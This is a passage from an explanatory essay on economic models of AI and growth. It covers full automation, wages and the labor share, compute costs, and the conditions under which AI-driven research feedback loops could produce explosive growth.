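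Growth can speed up in this way even when ideas get harder to find. If each 1 percent gain in productivity supports 3 percent more people and λ = 1, the growing number of inventors outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas as long as β is below 3.

Kremer tested the idea on estimates of world population going back a million years. The estimated growth rate was about 0.0004 percent a year until 10,000 BC, 0.04 percent from then until the year 1, 0.12 percent until 1900 and 1.3 percent between 1900 and 1990. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The theory predicts this order, but there are only five cases, and the regions differed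 in climate, crops and animals as well as size.

The ancient figures are mostly informed guesses, but we can show that growth sped up without them. Income per person in the United States is now roughly 100 times the minimum a person needs to survive. At 2 percent a year, incomes rise 100-fold in about 230 years, so if growth had always been that fast, Americans in the 1790s would have been at the edge of starvation and their grandparents could not have survived. The data can't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly for millennia, as Kremer's model implies, or stayed near zero and then jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. A smooth acceleration would be much better evidence about future growth than a single jump, because it suggests a mechanism that could start again.

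The pattern has broken down. As people became richer they had fewer children, and population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the population would reach infinity on November 13, 2026. On that date the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

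The argument from the long-run record that explosive growth is possible depends heavily on the starting point. It holds that because growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, it might rise tenfold again, to 30 percent. But if early growth was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. In both cases growth rose by close to 3 percentage points, and nothing in the record resembles the 27-point rise needed to go from 3 to 30 percent. Growth of 30 percent for 25 years would also make people about 700 times richer, and businesses would have to scrap and replace equipment at a pace that owners and workers would probably resist.

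An economist in 1600 could have used much the same arguments to dismiss 3 percent annual growth, and would have been wrong. Some growth also wouldn't need new infrastructure. Some people already spend $1 million a year, and raising average world income from $10,000 to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth. The historical record is a reason not to rule out explosive growth, but it barely helps in estimating how likely such growth is.

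### Human researchers and AI researchers

All of these estimates come from human research, and AI researchers may face different returns. Thousands of copies of one model may try similar ideas and duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ. They might also share results instantly and coordinate better, which would raise it. No historical series covers both human and AI researchers, so the existing data can't show which effect is larger.

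The usual formula also adds all researchers into a single number S, and Tadepalli objects that this makes enough first-year computer science students better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If some problems need better researchers rather than more of them, running more copies of a weak model will do less than an estimate of β suggests. The error may be small for human researchers, because their mix of talent changes slowly, but it could be large for AI, because the number of copies can grow much faster than their ability.

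Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvement would expand the automated research workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

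## Models in which computers can do all work

Suppose machines can do every job, including building more machines. A shortage of workers then no longer limits production, and the production function becomes

Y = A · K

K is the stock of machines, and A is now the output that a dollar of machines produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and machines wear out at a rate δ, the stock grows by sAK − δK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of machines, and therefore of output:

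growth rate = s · A − δ

If a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, machines lose 10 percent of their value a year, and people invest a quarter of output, growth is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 2.5 percent a year.

| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth if people invest 25% | Growth if people invest 56% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 2.5% | 18% |
| $1 | 15% | 46% |
| $2 | 40% | 102% |

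With full automation, returns to capital no longer diminish, so growth can continue at a constant rate even if technology stops improving. That rate isn't necessarily fast, but it rises if technology improves and A increases.

### What happens to wages

Trammell and Korinek find that in nearly every model where machines substitute easily for workers in production, growth becomes much faster and the labor share falls toward zero. If capital income starts at 40 percent of output and grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay constant, the labor share falls from 60 to 22 percent in ten years and to 5 percent in twenty. In the one exception they mention, machines can build other machines without human labor, but consumer goods still require labor under a Cobb-Douglas production function (σ = 1), so the labor share stays constant.

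Wages are harder to predict. If robots have the same mix of skills as people, their arrival is like immigration by people with the natives' skills, and wages don't change once there is enough equipment for everybody. If the mix differs, people can specialize in what they do relatively well and total wages rise, though workers who compete directly with robots may earn less.

Wages can also fall, because robots and workers compete for investment. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, some goods come from robots alone and others from people using equipment. When robots become more productive, investors move money out of the workers' equipment and into robots. With a capital share of one-third in the human sector, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by 29 percent. Technology in the human sector would have to improve at least half as fast as robots to keep wages from falling.

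Automation can also arrive without any breakthrough, since rising wages make expensive robots worth buying. Suppose a robot can do everything a worker can, costs $1 million and lasts as long as other equipment. With the same capital share, the robot becomes profitable once equipment per worker exceeds $500,000. An economy with $250,000 of equipment per worker, growing at 2 percent a year, would reach that level in 35 years even if the robot never became cheaper.

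### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024) show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that wages can fall well before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do increasingly complex tasks each year, and people do the tasks that are still too complex for machines.

Automating a task pushes wages up by raising output, because machines are plentiful and can now do more kinds of work, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Labor stays scarce, and earns more than a machine, as long as there are more machines per automated task than workers per remaining task. After that, some workers do the same tasks as machines and earn what a machine earns. With ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then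 fall by about 85 percent as that share grows to 91 percent.

Building more machines raises wages again, because each remaining human task becomes more valuable. Korinek's plain-language *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race, with σ set to 0.5.

| Scenario | Automation | Output growth | Wages |
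|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | About 2% | Rise steadily |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | 18% in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | 18% in the long run | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail | Not constant | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

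Their formulas also show that, with the simulations' parameters and some tasks always left to people, wages grow fastest when firms automate 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At 15 percent a year, wages still grow, by 6 percent. Above 18 percent, capital can't accumulate fast enough and wages collapse.

The 18 percent growth in the AGI scenarios comes from the equation at the start of this section, with A at 0.5 and δ at 10 percent. It requires people to invest 56 percent of output. Households in Korinek and Suh's model invest this much because the return on capital is so high. At an investment rate of 25 percent, the same economy would grow by only 2.5 percent.

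The size of the wage collapse also depends on the assumption that one unit of capital is exactly as productive as one worker in every automated task. Under this assumption, the wage falls 64 percent, from the 1.4 units implied by the simulations' starting values to 0.5. Trammell and Korinek point out that a different assumption would fit the same historical data equally well and give a different final wage. The simulations therefore show that a collapse is possible, but the data behind them don't determine how large it would be. The simulations also hold general technology constant, and wages could recover if AI improved it.

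### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks where the economy ends up after AGI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts with a formula for how much of a given kind of work gets done:

X = L + Q / α

L is the human labor used for a type of work, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. If α is infinite, no computer can do the work. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes α finite for every type of work, and assumes that total compute grows without limit. Work can then be feasible for a computer but too expensive to automate.

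He divides work into two types. *Bottleneck* work must expand for output to keep growing; otherwise, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and doing science. *Supplementary* work, perhaps hospitality or crafts, can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays bounded.

Computers eventually do all bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy while computers expanded everything else. Energy would become scarcer relative to other things, and its price would keep rising. But replacing an energy worker takes a finite amount of compute, so at some point using computers becomes worthwhile. People may still work in energy, but they no longer limit how much of it the economy has.

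This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which people and computers should each specialize in what they do relatively best. Restrepo replies that the principle doesn't require both sides to specialize. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country usually makes both goods, and its costs set the prices. Computers are like the large country here.

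Once computers do some of every kind of bottleneck work, a worker is worth a certain amount of compute. If replacing an engineer takes ten units, employing the engineer frees ten units for something else. Total output is then proportional to the sum of actual compute and the compute that workers save. If all work is bottleneck work,

Y = v · (Q + total compute needed to replace all workers)

where v is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Labor and compute used to multiply each other's usefulness, and now they simply add up.

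If an economy has 100 engineers who each save ten units of compute and 100 cleaners who each save two, together they are worth 1,200 units.

| Actual compute | Total resources | Labor share | Engineer's wage | Cleaner's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,200 | 55% | 10v | 2v |
| 10,000 | 11,200 | 11% | 10v | 2v |
| 100,000 | 101,200 | 1.2% | 10v | 2v |

In these models, wages settle at the value of the compute that would replace the worker. They stay positive because compute has other uses, but they stop rising with output. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, so there is no reason to automate their jobs. Output grows at the same rate as compute, so labor's share of income tends to zero.

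### Do workers gain or lose?

Restrepo proves that total wages do not fall below their level before AGI. If 1 percent of all workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and produced exactly as before, their output would be worth what they used to earn. A competitive economy already employs everyone where they add most to output, so the move can't increase total output. These workers must therefore earn at least as much in the AGI economy as their output in the zone would be worth.

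In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse because workers use machines from the beginning. Computers need the same capital, so its yearly rental price rises from about 16 to 50 percent of its value. Workers in a zone without AI would also have to pay that price, so they could not earn their old wages. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production needs scarce resources other than labor and compute. Real workers need land, energy and equipment, so the proof offers little reassurance about their wages.

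In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object that the proof compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they produce if AI owners gained overwhelming political power. Even where the proof holds, it covers only workers as a whole, so many individual workers could lose.

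### When AI also does science

Restrepo then lets computers do research. Technology follows the usual production function for ideas, with λ = 1 and with compute in place of researchers. In the long run it therefore grows at g_Q/β, where g_Q is the growth rate of compute. Output is proportional to technology times compute, so the two growth rates add up:

g_Y = g_Q · (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 10 percent a year and β is 3.1, its estimated value for the whole economy, output grows by 13.2 percent a year. If β were 1, output would grow by 20 percent. The growth rate of output stays constant in this model because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If better technology also made compute grow faster, output growth could accelerate.

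Restrepo also derives the share of compute that should go to science. The best long-run share is about 11 percent when g_Q is 10 percent, β is 3.1, the discount rate is 2 percent and the preference for smooth consumption is standard (γ = 2). An economy that starts with too little technology relative to its research resources should give science a larger share at first.

### The value of compute during the transition

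How the value of compute changes over time depends on what limits automation. If compute is the limit, software can already do the work, but firms don't have enough chips. Each new chip goes to a slightly less valuable use, so the value of compute falls steadily toward v while total wages rise. If algorithms are the limit, chips are plentiful, but nobody knows how to use them for certain tasks. The value of compute can then jump when a breakthrough opens up a valuable new use. When workers lose the last task that only they could do, their wages drop immediately to the cost of replacing them.

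Korinek and Suh describe what happens after a breakthrough when compute takes time to build. At first there are too few chips to replace everyone in the newly automated work, so the return on a chip equals the wage of the worker it replaces. That wage falls as more chips are built. Once chips have replaced everyone doing that work, wages elsewhere recover, while the return on chips keeps falling until it matches the return on other capital.

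Suppose a new AI system lets one H100 do skilled work as fast as a person, and that 50 million people each do such work for 2,000 hours a year at $60 an hour. Employers would pay up to $60 an hour for the first chip-hours, about 22 times the $2.74 that H100s rented for in October 2026. At that price, a chip used for 7,000 hours a year would bring in $420,000, enough to cover its $45,000 hardware cost in under six weeks.

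Supply can't respond that fast. The table assumes that 5 million chips are available for this work at first and that their number grows 2.6-fold a year. It also assumes that employers always spend $6 trillion a year on the work, and that workers stay in the occupation and accept the going rate.

| Years after the breakthrough | Chips doing the work | Price of an hour, from a person or a chip |
|---|---|---|
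| Before | 0 | $60 |
| 0 | 5 million | $44 |
| 1 | 13 million | $31 |
| 2 | 34 million | $18 |
| 3 | 88 million | $8.40 |
| 4 | 228 million | $3.50 |
| 5 | About 440 million | $1.88 |

The rental price stops falling at $1.88 per chip-hour, which is the owner's cost if the chip loses 17 percent of its value a year. Below that price, owners would lose money on new chips. Until the price falls that far, everyone else who rents chips also faces the higher price, and many existing uses of AI would no longer be worth paying for.

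Both ends of this range depend on how much compute the work needs. If replacing one worker takes ten H100s, employers will pay at most $6 per chip-hour, and the wage can't fall below $18.80. If it takes more than 32, the chips cost more than the worker. Actual rents of a few dollars suggest that the marginal chip rented in 2026 was not replacing a whole worker at $60 an hour. An increase in rents can still reflect new uses for chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names growing demand from Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of the roughly 30 percent rise in the first months of that year.

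If AI could do all work instead of one occupation, the rent might never fall to $1.88, because each additional chip would add as much output as the last. The interest rate would rise instead. If a chip-hour stayed worth $10 and the hardware still cost $45,000, owning a chip would return about 136 percent a year after wear and electricity, so nobody would lend money for much less. Chips would then earn the same return as other capital, as Korinek and Suh conclude, but all capital would earn far more than it does today.

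### How fast could the labor share fall?

In Restrepo's model, the labor share can't exceed the share of human brains in all computation:

labor share ≤ human compute / (human compute + machine compute)

Restrepo estimates the human brain's computing power at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. At the low end, 8 billion people have a combined 8 × 10^24. He puts the world's computers at 10^21, which makes the upper limit 99.99 percent, so the formula currently rules out almost nothing.

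The estimate of 10^21 is out of date. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of these were running. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026), so 20 million can do about 4 × 10^22 per second. This total assumes that every chip runs at peak speed, and it excludes chips from smaller designers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not track.

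The next table shows how long the upper limit takes to fall at two growth rates. The slower rate, 30 percent a year, is roughly how fast the computation bought by a constant budget would grow if chips kept improving at the historical pace Epoch AI describes. The faster rate is the 2.6-fold yearly increase that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

| Limit on the labor share | From 10^21, growing 30% a year | From 10^21, growing 2.6-fold | From 4 × 10^22, growing 30% a year | From 4 × 10^22, growing 2.6-fold |
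|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 years | 9 years | 20 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 43 years | 12 years | 29 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 52 years | 14 years | 38 years | 10 years |

Replacing a person may take 10^18 operations per second instead of 10^15, either because the brain performs more operations than the low estimate or because software is less efficient than the brain. That would add 26 years at the slower growth rate and 7 at the faster one. The growth rate matters more than the starting point. Using the newer estimate of compute makes the date 14 years earlier at the slower rate, but switching to the faster rate makes it earlier by at least as much in every row. These dates are not forecasts, because the limit applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work. Until then, the labor share can stay high no matter how many chips exist.

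### Can compute keep growing?

Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing. Thompson and colleagues argue that this hides important questions about the path to AGI, such as whether the world can afford to produce so much compute. Much of the past growth came from cheaper chips, but for ordinary processors, the yearly improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. AI chips have improved much faster since, but they face the same physical limits. Without better chips or software, increasing compute requires a proportional increase in spending.

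Epoch AI expected spending on compute to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. If chips improve by 30 percent a year, total compute can grow 2.6-fold a year only if spending doubles every year. At that rate, spending in 2031 would be about a third of today's gross world product. The faster columns in the table therefore require AI to raise economic growth long before the labor share gets close to zero. Epoch AI finds that growth in compute has already slowed somewhat, with the computing power added each quarter growing about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

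Better software can make up for some of this, since a lower α has the same effect as more compute. Thompson and colleagues report that from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, while more efficient hardware added a factor of 45. More recently, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

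Thompson and colleagues also argue that some fields may need enormous amounts of compute. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI score was 16 percent in August 2025 despite a thousandfold increase in the cost per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Thompson and colleagues' broader point about cost still applies, because people may remain cheaper than AI for some tasks that AI can do. They cite an analysis of computer vision in which employing people stays cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

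### Scarce land and energy

If production needs land as well as machines, returns to machines diminish again, because the supply of land is fixed. The size of this effect depends on land's share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5 percent. In a Cobb-Douglas model with fully automated production, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by that share. With a share of 5 percent, technology that improves by 1 percent a year gives 20 percent annual output growth. If labor is the scarce input instead and capital's share is one-third, the same improvement gives 1.5 percent.

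Workers do worse when resources are scarce. If machines can perfectly replace people and technology improves only the machines, wages tend to zero, because the growing number of machines competes with people for the same land. Korinek and Suh add a resource with a 10 percent share to their business-as-usual scenario, in which some human tasks always remain. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital. They hold general technology constant, which makes the result more pessimistic.

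These calculations assume that the resource share stays constant. If machines can't make up for missing energy or minerals, the share rises as output grows, and growth eventually stops. The limit may be far away, since people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. But if energy use rose in proportion to output, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would close that gap in about 32 years. Physical limits therefore give little reason to doubt that explosive growth could last a few decades, but good reason to doubt that it could last a century.

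### Physical work

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that some tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic, are easy for computers, while things people do without thinking, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for computers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) uses the paradox to argue that labor may keep a positive share of income. If machines can't do some essential physical work at any price, and physical and cognitive work combine in a Cobb-Douglas production function, the labor share settles at the weight of physical work in production. If that weight is one-half, workers still receive half of all income, however much compute there is.

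The result depends on physical work being impossible to automate. If automating it is possible but takes a very large amount of compute, compute eventually grows enough to do it, and Restrepo's conclusion holds again. Bara gives an example in which an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations, ten million times as many as an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows by 22 percent a year. Machines can then take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

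Those dates come from a mistake in the units. Bara sets the world's compute at 10^22 operations per *year*, but the estimate behind that number is 10^22 per *second*, or about 3 × 10^29 per year. With the correct figure, machines could do all the cognitive work from the start and all the physical work after about six years. The example also has only half a million full-time workers. For 3.5 billion workers, physical work would take about 50 years to automate at Bara's growth rate and about 10 years if compute grew 2.6-fold a year. Neither version includes the cost of building the robots, which could delay automation further.

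Restrepo's own answer is to let Q stand for a bundle of compute and energy that can also run machinery. This keeps the mathematics simple but assumes that the supply of robots grows as easily as the supply of chips.

### Demand for human work

People may also prefer that humans do certain work. Restrepo thinks enough compute can usually overcome this preference. Patients might prefer a human therapist to an equally good machine, but perhaps not to one that knows them perfectly and is available at any hour. Thompson and colleagues object that machines cannot replace athletes in this way, because spectators pay to see human struggle.

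Sport might not slow the rest of the economy, however. Thompson and colleagues show that output can grow without limit as long as computers can do *some* set of tasks that is sufficient for growth, even if other work stays human forever. Restrepo's conclusions about growth therefore don't require full AGI. Thompson and colleagues don't extend this argument to wages. Wages can grow too if spending on human services grows along with income.

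Suppose output rises tenfold and people spend 20 percent of it on services whose entire price goes to human workers. If the labor share was 60 percent before, total wages more than triple even though the share falls to 20 percent. If people spend only 2 percent on such services, total wages fall by two-thirds.

Trammell and Korinek compare human workers to horses and sailboats, which engines replaced in most of their uses. Total spending on both has risen and fallen with fashion and technology without approaching zero. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as work in which people might stay in demand, but theory doesn't determine what such work would pay.

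Governments could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call work such as that of priests and judges "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of it would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. They also simulate a government that slows automation in the baseline AGI scenario to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

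## Models in which AI speeds up research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that beat every human at intellectual work could therefore design a still better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But it might not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

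Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given computer, and hold research effort constant for now. In suitable units, the production function for ideas becomes

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where dS/dt is the speed at which S improves. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β), so the outcome depends on whether β is below, at or above zero. In the table, S starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 20 percent a year.

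| β | Growth rate | S after 5 years | After 9.5 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Keeps rising | 4 | 400 | Infinite from year 10 |
| 0 | Constant | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.5 | Falls toward zero | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |

The measured values of β are all above zero, but in Good's scenario research effort isn't constant. If AI does all the software research on a fixed set of chips, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. With λ = 1, the equation becomes

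dS/dt = S^(1−β) · S = S^(2−β)

and the dividing line moves from zero to one. Since estimates of β for AI software are scattered around 1, Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

### Automating the production of ideas

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, analyzes how automation affects research. Its model divides research into tasks, as other models divide production, and has machines take over more of them.

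In these models, automation can drive technological progress the way growth in the number of researchers does today. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is 0.5 and machines take over 5 percent of the remaining human research tasks each year. The same researchers then concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of each done. If machines are plentiful, total research effort grows by about 11 percent a year. If β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, is 3.1, technology improves by 3.4 percent a year with no increase in the number of researchers.

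If machines do all the work in both production and research, output reaches infinity at a finite date, however large β is. Because production is fully automated, capital grows faster whenever technology improves. The additional capital does more research, which improves technology further, so growth keeps speeding up.

If σ is 1, an explosion can start while people still do part of the work, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. With σ below 1, an explosion is impossible if people always do at least one essential task.

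### Several feedback loops at once

Davidson and colleagues extend this analysis to an economy in which several kinds of research help one another. Better software makes each chip more productive, better chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers improve both software and chips. There is also an economic loop, in which AI raises output and people invest part of the additional output in more chips. Growth becomes explosive if

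f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used below |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of the labor tasks in producing goods and services that AI does | varies |
| f_S, f_H, f_A | The same share in research on software, on chips (hardware) and on all other technology | varies |
| β_S | Diminishing returns to software research | 1 |
| β_H | Diminishing returns to chip research | 0.2 |
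| β_A | Diminishing returns to research on all other technology | 3.1 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 1/3 |

To see where the condition comes from, suppose that σ and λ are 1, the number of people is constant, and effective compute rises by 1 percent. Software research effort then rises by f_S percent, which eventually improves software by f_S/β_S percent. Chips improve by f_H/β_H percent in the same way.

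More effective compute also raises output. People invest part of the gain, so the stock of capital, including chips, eventually rises by f_Y percent. General technology improves by f_A/β_A percent, which also raises output and investment. The additional capital produces still more output to invest, which multiplies the effect of technology on capital by 1/(1−α), or 1.5 with these values.

Effective compute is the product of software quality, chip quality and the number of chips, so percentage gains in the three add up. If a 1 percent increase in effective compute leads to a further increase of more than 1 percent, each round of this feedback loop produces a larger gain than the one before.

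The next table shows how much AI would have to do for the sum to reach 1. The last column repeats the calculation for the case where chips reach physical limits and β_H rises to 1.

| Where AI does the same share of the work | Share needed | If β_H were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all research | 13% | 29% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 50% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |
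| Other research only | Not possible | Not possible |

Completely automating software research alone brings the sum to exactly 1, but an explosion requires a sum above 1. Automating all other research contributes only 0.48, less than half of what is required.

The low thresholds come almost entirely from chips, whose term is five times the automated share. The 0.2 behind that multiple describes several decades in which engineers kept finding ways to shrink transistors, and progress may not stay that easy. The low thresholds are also doubtful because engineers have used computers to lay out circuits for decades and chip progress has not exploded. Either those tools do a smaller share of the work than it appears, or setting σ to 1 overstates how easily machines can compensate for scarce human work.

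The research institute Forethought assessed the same loops more informally in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). It put the chance that full automation would lead to accelerating progress at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip design together, and 90 percent if robots also built the chips. The last figure is high because doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build, so even a small improvement in robot technology would make that loop accelerate. These are rough judgments by Forethought's staff, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

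### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation with parameters chosen to match trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years.

With the values above, software contributes 1 to the sum and the other sectors contribute 0.32. When software research is fully automated and β_S is 1, the growth rate of software is proportional to the quantity and quality of the hardware. Software would therefore improve at a constant rate on a fixed set of chips, and twice as fast if hardware doubled. Faster software progress then speeds up chip research and investment a little. A 5 percent share in the other sectors is enough to complete this feedback loop, and the sum stays above 1 as long as β_S is below about 1.5.

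The six years don't include the time it takes to automate software research. The result also relies on β staying constant while technology improves by many orders of magnitude, far outside the range of the data behind it.

### When human tasks hold research back

The thresholds above assume that σ is 1. If σ is lower, the tasks left to people become a bottleneck, and Tadepalli derives the limit they put on research. With L human researchers and a share a of tasks automated, total research effort cannot exceed

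L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

however much compute there is. The table applies the full model to a laboratory with 100 human researchers, a σ of 0.5 and enough compute to do the work of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 more. People and machines always work where they add most.

| AI labor, in researcher-equivalents | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
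| 10,000 | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 9,251 | 92,584 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labor raises research effort by only 10 percent, and research effort can't exceed 400 however much compute is added. When AI can do 99 percent of the tasks, the same increase raises research effort 84-fold, and the limit is a million.

Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. With σ at 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to people raises the limit fourfold. An explosion can therefore continue even if AI never does every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough for the limit to rise faster than research gets harder. If automation stops anywhere short of 100 percent, the growth rate eventually falls. Jones and Tonetti, whose work the next section covers, argue that such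 weak links restrain the explosion.

The same table also shows the opposite problem. With 1,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labor, moving from 90 to 99 percent of tasks adds almost nothing, because the laboratory has already put all its people and chips to work. An AI that can do more kinds of tasks spreads the same chips over more of them. Tadepalli concludes that better *capability*, meaning a larger share of tasks that AI can do, adds no automated labor by itself. More AI labor on fixed hardware has to come from *efficiency*, meaning more research output per unit of compute. An explosion driven by software needs both:

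efficiency growth ÷ research growth > 1

shrinkage of the human share ÷ ((1 − σ) × research growth) > 1

A surplus on one ratio can't make up for a shortfall on the other. The efficiency ratio is 1.07, one of the estimates of returns to software research given earlier. Tadepalli based the capability ratio on the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The evaluation group METR found that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If research work has the same mix of task lengths as METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Excluding the part of the trend that came from more compute, the capability ratio is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

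Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations that Tadepalli ran with inputs drawn from the published ranges. That share depends on how wide he made the ranges, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80 percent of the simulations. The capability figure depends on METR's 96 test tasks resembling real AI research, in which the hard part may be choosing a direction rather than finishing a long task. The model also counts better judgment on a task AI can already do as a gain in efficiency, so it can't represent an explosion that starts with AI choosing research directions better than any person.

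### Experiments need computing power

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for their experiments. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips might produce many ideas but be unable to test them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research effort as a combination of labor and experimental compute. They suppose that AI has replaced human researchers, hold hardware fixed and ask when software progress explodes. The answer depends on how easily labor replaces experiments:

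| σ between labor and experimental compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | β < λ |
| 1 | β < λ × labor's weight in research |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, the usual condition for an explosion applies, which is that β must be below 1 when λ is 1. If σ is 1 and labor has a weight of one-third, β must be below 0.33, which is lower than nearly all the estimates for AI software. If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers soon stops helping, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find.

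Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent for every 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This suggests that labor and compute are good substitutes.

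A second version of the model, which assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the newest AI models, gave the opposite result. AI models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that people can't replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that are only useful in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes.

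The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of experiments at the scale of the newest models constant, although the second version requires a measure of that number. The assumed ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments 90 percent.

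The compute objection has two replies. First, better researchers may need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully or learn from small experiments what used to require large ones. If AI gets steadily better at this, a fixed stock of chips supports more research each year. Second, hardware need not stay fixed. A shortage of chips can stop an explosion driven by software alone, but in the network model AI also improves chips and pays for more of them. That would relieve the shortage, though more slowly, because factories take time to build.

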